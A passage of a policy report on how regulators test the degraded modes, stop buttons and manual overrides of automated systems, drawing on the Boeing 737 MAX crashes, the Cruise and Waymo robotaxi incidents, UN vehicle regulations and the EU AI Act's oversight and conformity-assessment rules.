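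The EU regulation accounts for this by requiring a firm's continuity plan to include other ways of managing outstanding orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must review and test these arrangements every year. They are harder to assess than order cancellation because a tester has to judge whether people made sensible decisions, not just check that no orders remain.

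In the dispatch example, the AI's proposals on the screen correspond to open orders, and ambulances already on the road correspond to positions. Clearing the screen does not turn back an ambulance heading for the wrong patient. A test of the stop button should therefore also check whether dispatchers can see which crews left because of the AI's recent proposals and can still redirect them.

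## The Boeing 737 MAX and the manual override its certification assumed

An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so when its automation fails, it is safe only if the pilots have it under control. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, assuming that pilots would counter a fault in one automated function within seconds. That assumption proved wrong in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

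### How pilots could override MCAS

The MAX's engines, larger than those of earlier 737s, tended to push its nose up further when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the MAX had to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

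It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor measured too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. Pilots could then respond in three ways:

1. pull back on the control column and hold the nose up by force;
2. press the trim switches on the column, which drive the stabiliser back electrically;
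3. flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

Pressing the trim switches stopped MCAS, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Only the cutout switches, like a factory's emergency stop, kept it off until somebody reset them.

### What Boeing and the FAA assumed

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to KNKT, this rating allowed the failure to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours and did not require a detailed analysis of its causes. A hazardous rating would have lowered the limit to once in 10 million hours, and meeting that limit generally takes two sensors.

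The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about the pilots, which the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing assumed that pilots would easily notice the fault and could counter it with normal movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

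Boeing allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react, according to ThePrint. KNKT traces a similar figure to FAA guidance on testing automated flight controls, which says that testers must wait at least three seconds after recognising a fault during climb or cruise before acting. This delay keeps the test from being too easy, but it does not show that airline pilots will act within three seconds.

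The delay matters because the stabiliser keeps moving. At its normal rate of 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS moved it 0.81 degrees in three seconds. In the original design it stopped at 0.6 degrees, after little more than two seconds. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which takes about nine seconds. A pilot who let MCAS finish had to correct about three times as much movement as one who stopped it after three seconds. Two full movements without correction were enough to push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

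Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column grew heavy and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the pilots faced none of the other alarms it would set off. Boeing did not simulate repeated activations either. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would trim away each movement. The NTSB describes a new simulator evaluation after Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, but KNKT concludes that no simulator test let it move the full 2.5 degrees.

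Boeing had evidence that a slow pilot reaction could be fatal. In July 2015 it recorded a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds and noted that a reaction slower than 10 seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast. *That timeline on page 100 is really something*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes this from a congressional report. According to the report, Boeing never shared the data with the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's list of Boeing records includes e-mails from as early as November 2012 about a test pilot who took 10 seconds to respond.

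### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS, set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for the whole flight, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and his instructions helped the crew regain control, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House committee's Democratic staff. They landed safely, but the captain did not report using the cutout switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, fought more than 20 MCAS activations and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

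KNKT's findings on the two flights differ from Boeing's assumptions at almost every step:

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots react within about three seconds. | On the flight that crashed, the captain pulled the column in under 2 seconds. He used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for 10 seconds, and the next time after 8. |
| The column alone is enough to control the aircraft. | The pull on the column reached 103 pounds and the aircraft still lost height. The regulatory limit for a short effort with both hands is 75 pounds. |
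| Pilots trim away the force each time. | After the first officer took over, he trimmed too little, so the stabiliser's movements added up. |
| Pilots recognise the fault and follow the memorised procedure. | The first crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. The second crew never recognised it. |
| The cutout switches are available but not needed. | On the first flight, nothing else stopped the repeated activations. |

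This captain would have passed a test that timed only the first reaction, because he pulled the column quickly enough. The difficult part was everything he and his first officer had to do next.

The pilots had good reasons to be confused. They had learned to recognise a fault in which the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS paused, and it stopped when they used the trim switches. The noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the trim wheel. The pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out of their manual and the FAA had agreed.

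After the crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that required pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. About 35 seconds later the first officer called for the cutout switches, according to The Seattle Times. Using the switches stopped MCAS but left the pilots with only the hand wheel to bring the stabiliser back, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains.

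The crew could not turn the trim wheel far enough. FlightGlobal, drawing on the Ethiopian investigators' final report, describes the force needed as "unbearable". The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on, most likely to find another way to relieve the force. This also reactivated MCAS, which put the aircraft into a final dive that killed all 157 people on board.

French investigators put more blame on the crew, according to AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*. They said the pilots used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust when the aircraft flew too fast, which together made the forces unmanageable. The NTSB objected that Boeing had told all operators about MCAS four months earlier. But the French investigators also noted that the airline had passed the information on through an electronic system that could not check whether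 pilots understood it. Even if the crew made mistakes, the hand wheel had worked for the first Lion Air crew and failed here, in a faster aircraft that was further out of trim. A test of the wheel under easier conditions would not have revealed this failure.

### Realistic tests of pilots

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX wherever safety depended on pilots responding immediately and correctly, taking into account every alarm that might accompany the fault. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should improve the design, procedures or training. The NTSB wanted the same for all other large airliners certified in the US, and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show which action to take first when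 several alarms go off at once.

The problem predated the MAX. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people are to make mistakes when operating a particular system. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blocked speed sensors from the succession of failure messages.

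KNKT notes that the test pilots who take part in such tests have exceptional skill and know the aircraft better than most airline pilots, although their training includes imitating an average crew. Airline pilots took part in setting the training requirements for the MAX, but that process did not cover the failure that caused the crashes.

### Boeing's staff as the FAA's representatives

Boeing's own employees did part of the approval work. US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to private individuals and organisations. Since 2009 the FAA has authorised Boeing to choose staff who act as the agency's representatives and can, for instance, find that a design complies with the safety rules.

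The main argument for delegation is the FAA's limited capacity. KNKT cites a 2011 audit in which a US government inspector general accepted that FAA employees could not personally oversee every aspect of aviation. At one manufacturer, delegated representatives had made about 90% of the findings on whether a new design complied. Delegation is meant to free FAA staff to concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety.

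Insiders also know the design well. According to the timeline quoted on PPRuNe, one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS still went into service with that weakness.

KNKT faulted both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher MCAS limit but had not updated the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. The FAA had not sufficiently supervised the work it delegated to Boeing. It had delegated the assessment of MCAS entirely to Boeing, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). The House committee's staff called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed the agency's closeness to Boeing.

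Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, an independent certifier might also have approved MCAS, because it would have applied the same guidance on how pilots react. Foreign regulators did not catch the problem either. Indonesian officials spent ten days at Boeing in April 2017 and heard about MCAS in a general introduction to the aircraft, but the visit was too short to cover everything they wanted to discuss. They validated the certificate the following month.

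Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical design feature of an airliner. It must also approve the employees a manufacturer selects as its representatives.

The FAA had let the MAX fly again a month earlier. An expert board had accepted Boeing's new safety assessment, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly in response to the same steep angle. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator.

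### The ability to intervene

European rules require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The manufacturer must show this for each piece of equipment, alone and in combination with the rest. In its guidance, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, warns that training often cannot make up for a design known to cause errors. It also advises against putting so many guards on an engine's shutdown control that the crew cannot use it in time. These requirements date from 2007, ten years before the MAX entered service, so a rule that people must be able to intervene is not enough without a realistic test.

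For an AI product, such a test should reproduce the cause of a fault as well as its effect. With the ambulance dispatch system, a tester could corrupt the location data during a busy simulated shift, so that the ranking goes wrong while other alarms sound and callers wait. The test should use ordinary dispatchers who do not know which fault is coming. Similarly, a test of driverless cars should involve the remote staff who normally assist the cars.

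Timing should continue after a dispatcher presses the stop button, until people have taken charge of every open call and every crew already on the road. The tester should also report the slowest times, because an average can hide the cases in which people die. Boeing's typical pilot reacted in about 4 seconds, but the danger was in reactions that took more than 10 seconds.

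## Driverless cars and the tests of their fallback behaviour

Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can stop when its automation fails. Its usual degraded mode is a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, in which a car that can no longer drive safely slows down and halts where it should do the least harm. That may be a hard shoulder, the kerb or, if the car can reach nothing better, its current lane. Two failures in San Francisco show that stopping is hard to do safely. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along the road while pulling over, and in December 2025 Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut.

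### The rules for taking over and stopping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets figures for this fallback manoeuvre. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A driver stays in the seat and must be available to take over. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

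When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If it knows of the reason in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop in time if nobody responded. For a fault or an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The request then runs to a timetable:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | A visual warning appears, with a sound or vibration. The car keeps driving and may slow down. |
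| After 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more insistent and includes vibration. |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car begins the minimal-risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights. |
| At standstill | The system switches off. The car does not move again without a person's input, and the system stays unavailable until the next engine start. |

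After a severe failure, such as a loss of power supply, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once.

The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is gentler than an emergency stop. At the top permitted speed of 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that does not slow down during the ten seconds after the first warning travels 361 metres. Braking then takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres, for a total of 524 metres. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres.

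During a fallback manoeuvre, a driverless car must stop wherever doing so reduces the risk most under the circumstances. Only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may drive faster than 60 km/h. A system without that ability stops in its lane, so a car standing in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on may have fully complied with the rules.

The regulation depends less on human reactions than the Boeing 737 MAX's certification did, because the car stops even if the driver never responds. The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movements.

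Drivers can normally override the driving system by steering or by braking harder than it does, but the system may weaken or suppress their input if it has detected an imminent collision. This protects against a panicked jerk of the wheel, but it also makes manual override partly dependent on the car's perception of the road, which may be the fault the driver is trying to correct.

### Type approval

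Before a maker can sell such a car, it needs *type approval*, a public authority's approval of the design. The maker submits one representative vehicle to a *technical service*, the organisation that carries out or witnesses the tests for the authority. The assessment has three parts:

- *Audit.* Assessors examine the maker's safety management and hazard analysis, and spot-check whether the car matches the documents. They also simulate a fault in at least one unit of the system and watch how it reacts.
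- *Track tests.* The car meets stationary vehicles, pedestrian dummies, blocked lanes and other cars cutting in. Testers may induce faults to trigger the minimal-risk manoeuvre. They check that it ends only when the driver takes over or the car stands still, that the hazard lights come on, and that nobody can reactivate the system straight away.
- *Road tests.* The car drives in ordinary traffic, for at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if its design allows, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. Testers must override it with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake.

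The authority chooses the test parameters, so a maker cannot tune the car to a known speed and distance. Simulation can supplement the physical tests but not replace them. These strengths make the tests the closest of the precedents discussed so far to a certification test of both a degraded mode and a manual override.

The tests have limits. In the fault check, authorities may not simulate failures in several units at once. This keeps the test manageable, but several units can fail together in a real emergency. The road tests use a car without faults, so they don't show what happens when the system fails among other drivers who aren't expecting it. All the tests cover only how a single car behaves.

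Robotaxis such as Cruise's and Waymo's fall outside this scheme. They carry passengers through city streets with nobody at the wheel, and the United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and California also requires permits for driverless operation.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and put her in the path of a driverless Cruise car, according to Luu's summary of the report of an investigation commissioned by Cruise. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

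The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate the technical cause, found that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and misjudged its own position. These errors together led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

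Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another collision. This car might well have passed a test that staged a light side impact and checked whether it reached the kerb. The fault was in how it chose between pulling over and staying put, which relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the woman.

A test would have to include a situation in which the usual fallback is the wrong action. Regulation 157 requires a car to respond to a collision that a careful driver would have noticed, for instance by stopping, and the technical service checks this. But in the regulation's listed track scenarios, the pedestrian dummies stand in the road or walk across it, and none ends up under the car. For a city taxi, a tester could place a dummy under the car after a first impact and require the car not to move until a person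 has confirmed that moving is safe.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision, and said that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. There is little evidence from the road on whether the change works, because General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the new software had been used for long in driverless service.

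Cruise's account of the crash was also incomplete. In early communications with some regulators, it said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company called itself "profoundly remorseful".

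Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that investigated these dealings, Quinn Emanuel, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own. Anyone who monitors such systems after approval should therefore be able to see the recorded data, not only the maker's summary of it.

### The Waymo cars that waited for an answer

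On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars' fallback is to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a member of staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests to staff, and the resulting backlog delayed answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's Department of Emergency Management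 advised residents to stay at home.

A certifier would need to know how many cars got stuck and for how long, but the figure of 7,000 doesn't measure either.

A fallback that works for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 20 staff each need half a minute to answer a request, and every car drives for ten minutes before it needs another answer. A single car on a test drive waits half a minute each time. Together the staff can answer 40 requests a minute, so with 800 cars, each car gets an answer only once every 800 ÷ 40 = 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and stands still for the other ten. With 1,600 cars, each would stand still for 30 minutes out of every 40.

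This does not happen on an ordinary day, because the cars run into difficulties at different times. A power cut gives them all the same difficulty at once, and no test of a single car would reveal this weakness.

During the outage Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then announced a software update for the whole fleet that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. This is a sensible remedy if it reduces the number of requests from the cars. In the example above, halving that number would remove almost all of the waiting. To show that the update works, Waymo would need to get through another large outage, or simulate one with the real number of cars and staff on shift. A few test drives past dark traffic lights would not be enough.

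The ambulance dispatch product could fail in the same way if its degraded mode leaves uncertain cases to the dispatchers. A motorway pile-up or a heatwave may bring many unusual calls at once, and the dispatchers would then have many more uncertain cases to handle when they have the least time.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

A broader UN regulation, Regulation 185, would cover systems that do all of the driving, including in cars without a steering wheel or pedals. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected date about a month after the approval, which was too early.

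The forum also drew up a parallel *global technical regulation* under a separate treaty, to which the United States belongs. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting the text into national law. The regulation's effect on American robotaxis therefore depends on whether and how the United States adopts it.

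Regulation 185 requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Its makers must provide:

- a safety management system, which auditors examine and which covers the whole life of the product;
- a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the test methods are credible;
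- monitoring and reports on how the cars perform once they are in use.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. This makes sense because no fixed list of tests can cover everything that happens in a city, and a list written before October 2023 would probably not have included a person trapped under the car. A safety case requires the company to look for such situations itself. But if the company makes a wrong assumption and the assessor shares it, the argument still looks complete, a weakness that Boeing's safety assessment also had. To test a fallback manoeuvre, an authority would do well to choose some of the failures itself and see what the car does.

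Reporting after approval could reveal what the tests missed, but only if companies have to report the right events. In an April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, objected that the draft made companies report when a car fails to reach its fallback condition, but not when it reaches it in an unsafe place or when conflicts occur on the way. If SAE is right, a Waymo car that stopped in the middle of an intersection could count as a successful fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later status report lists three proposals that the drafting group had accepted since January, and SAE's is not among them. The group did amend the fallback requirements before the vote, so the final text may deal with part of the problem.

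### Emergency responders in California

California has rules for when driverless cars get in the way of emergency responders. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, has required companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to equip their cars with a voice link through which responders at the scene can talk to a person. Officials can also send an electronic order to keep an area clear, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV's 2026 rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds.

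The order is a kind of kill switch for one district, and people outside the company decide when to use it. It also allows for some emergencies in which the safe state is an empty street, so stopping the car there is not enough.

Both limits are easy to measure, but they cover only how quickly the company responds, not how quickly the cars move. A company could comply by sending out its instruction after 90 seconds while a stalled car went on blocking a fire engine. In December 2025 the cars were stuck because staff could not answer them quickly enough, and a call from the fire service might have gone to the same overloaded team, a problem that a test call at a quiet time would not reveal.

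A more useful exercise would simulate a citywide power cut and, during it, order the company to clear its cars from several blocks. Observers would record how long the company takes to answer the call, when the instruction reaches the fleet and when the last car leaves. Some cars should be unable to move by themselves, so that observers also see who comes to fetch them.

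## The EU AI Act's rules on stopping and overriding AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers far more products than California's time limits, which apply only to driverless cars. Its scope ranges from recruitment software to systems that keep power grids safe. In principle, people must be able to override and stop every system that the Act classes as high-risk. But the Act sets no time limits for this, and in most cases the company selling the system judges for itself whether it complies. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

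### What Articles 14 and 15 require

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. In the dispatch example, the software company is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also have two emergency controls:

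- They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- They can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state.

In a control room, reversing a ranking would be much harder than disregarding or overriding it, because it would mean recalling a crew that has already left. Article 14 does not specify how much of a decision must still be reversible once people have acted on it.

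Article 14 also does not specify how quickly the system must halt, what counts as a safe state, or whether the stop must work when the software has frozen. Nor does it require the stop to stay in force until somebody resets it, as a factory's emergency stop does. All its controls apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product needs only a weak one. The provider may also leave a measure for the deployer to carry out, in which case the stop might be only a written instruction in the manual.

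The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A degraded mode is therefore optional, and a dispatch product without one could still comply if it were resilient in other ways.

Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how long the system takes to stop or how often the stop fails. On measurement, the Act only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and methods. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before sale against metrics and thresholds that they choose themselves in advance.

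### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification of faces | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
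| Other uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure and emergency dispatch | The provider |
| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | A notified body or the maker, depending on the law for that product |
| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the law for that product names; Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly |

For the second group, Article 43 requires *internal control*, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Makers in the third group may assess their own products only if the law governing that type of product allows it and they have followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

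Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three steps of internal control. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide for companies, describes the assessment as the point at which "you find out whether you did the work". The assessment doesn't require anyone to press the stop button, although the documentation should include the provider's earlier tests.

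A notified body also works mainly from documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and later monitors the quality system. However, it can demand further tests, and must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it, so someone outside the company can at least insist on seeing the kill switch work.

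### A waterworks and a control room

Annex III of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that serves only efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that controls how much chlorine goes into a town's drinking water is therefore high-risk, but one that only schedules the pumps for hours when electricity is cheap may not be.

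Closing the valve to stop the chlorine system would let germs through, and leaving it where it was could poison people if the last dose was wrong. A sensible safe state might be a fixed dose that a human operator then adjusts. The provider chooses this state, describes it in the documentation, examines that documentation itself and declares that the product complies, so a product with a badly chosen safe state can go into use without anyone outside the company noticing.

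The dispatch product follows the same route. Its provider could pay a laboratory to test the stop button but could not get a certificate from a notified body under the Act. Notified bodies are authorised for particular types of system, and the European Union's 2026 list includes only the biometric ones from Annex III.

Authorities can intervene after a product goes on sale. The Commission's AI Office, for instance, can order access to a system and inspect the company's premises. It supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but national authorities still supervise systems used in critical infrastructure. An authority could use these powers to test a stop button, but is not required to.

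Deployers must suspend use of an AI system if a serious risk emerges, as the German engineering association VDE notes. If no outsider has checked the system, that emergency could be the first independent test of its stop control.

According to VDE, a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes it planned and documented in advance. A provider that had planned and documented regular retraining would therefore not need a new assessment each time, even if the retraining changed how often dispatchers overrode the ranking.

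### The state of the European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details missing from Articles 14 and 15. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

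The quality management standard is the furthest along. A standards catalogue lists CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) as EN 18286, without the "pr" that marks a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft risk management standard went to the Commission in December 2025, before public comment.

A single draft originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The committee then split it, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May, covers only logging. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed on 7 August, and the German standards body accepted comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Searches in early December 2026 found no public draft on robustness.

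The table of contents that DIN published shows that the human oversight draft takes up several problems from the earlier cases. It has clauses on:

- the time people have to react;
- situations in which no human can intervene in real time;
- overload and conflict;
- separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output;
- the transition to a safe state.

Only one heading mentions testing, and it concerns automation bias. The clause on the safe state could include tests of the stop, but it is at most about a page long. The scope in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is "not specific to any particular sector", so the standard is unlikely to set a time limit in seconds for ambulance dispatch. It could still require each provider to set a limit and prove that the product meets it. Two international documents, ISO/IEC TS 8200 on controllability and IEEE 7009 on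 fail-safe design, deal with stopping more directly, but neither is a harmonised standard under the Act.

Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) has published non-binding guides to fill the gap. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) proposes a "forced error mode", in which the system is made to give wrong outputs to test whether users notice. This is a useful test of manual override, as long as dispatchers face the false rankings in an exercise and not during real calls. For the stop button, the guide recommends only a governance measure that keeps humans involved, and it proposes no test.

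AESIA's *Robustness guideline* recommends more specifically that a system shut down automatically if it raises an alert and nobody responds within a time considered safe. A self-driving car does something similar when its driver ignores a request to take over. In a control room, however, dispatchers may fail to respond because they are overwhelmed, and an automatic shutdown would then remove the ranking when they need it most. The guideline also calls for the test environment to be identical to the live one, a condition Knight Capital's eighth server would not have met. Its advice may reach well beyond Spain, since AESIA says the Commission's working group will base European guides on the Spanish ones.

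To save time, the standards organisations agreed to skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in the public comment round. Comments are then held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. If the human oversight draft takes this route, any comment made in September that it lacked a test of the stop button would have to wait for the second edition.

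### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The European Union's 2026 amendments moved the start of the high-risk duties as follows:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply and emergency dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU gives two main reasons for the delay. First, standards, official guidance and many of the national enforcement authorities were late. Second, starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much, because they would have had to guess what compliance meant and perhaps redo the work later.

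The argument against the delay is that people remain exposed to the risks in the meantime, much as the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani argued about AI in machinery. The standards may also still not be ready by the new dates, which are fixed. The amendments only call on the Commission to ensure that support is in place by then.

The high-risk rules apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date. This exemption covers the product type, so a provider that sold its first copy in November 2027 could go on selling the same design for years. A private water company could use an unchanged system indefinitely without its stop button having to meet Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a public ambulance service could use an exempt dispatch product only until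 then.

A delay was probably unavoidable once the standards were late, because a provider cannot prove much about a stop button without knowing what the button must do. The exemption for existing products is harder to defend, because adding a working stop to a dispatch product is a modest change and the products already in use are the ones that can hurt people now.

### Is self-assessment enough?

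Supporters of self-assessment can point to the range of products the Act covers. A stop that takes a minute is fine for software that sorts job applications but far too slow for a chlorine valve. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching duties such as human oversight and robustness to how severe and uncertain the risks are. Self-assessment is also quick, because a provider can check a new version in-house without waiting for a notified body, and the EU's system for designating those bodies is behind schedule.

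Levy and Perl (2026) object in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the Act nor comparable rules elsewhere define acceptable risk in numbers or provide a way to measure it. They cite the legal scholar Ebers, who argues that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. On this view, a system with complete documentation can be certified even if it would fail such scrutiny.

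The proposed remedy has two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests then establish whether the system stays below that limit, without access to the model's internals. The tests vary the model's inputs at random and estimate how often its answer becomes wrong, but they do not cover deliberate attacks.

This method works better for testing software than for testing people. One step uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of n random samples is likely to be from the true value. The probability of an error of t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Keeping the error below one percentage point (t = 0.01) with 95% confidence therefore requires about 18,400 samples. A computer can replay that many old emergency calls, but no ambulance service could stage that many exercises with dispatchers.

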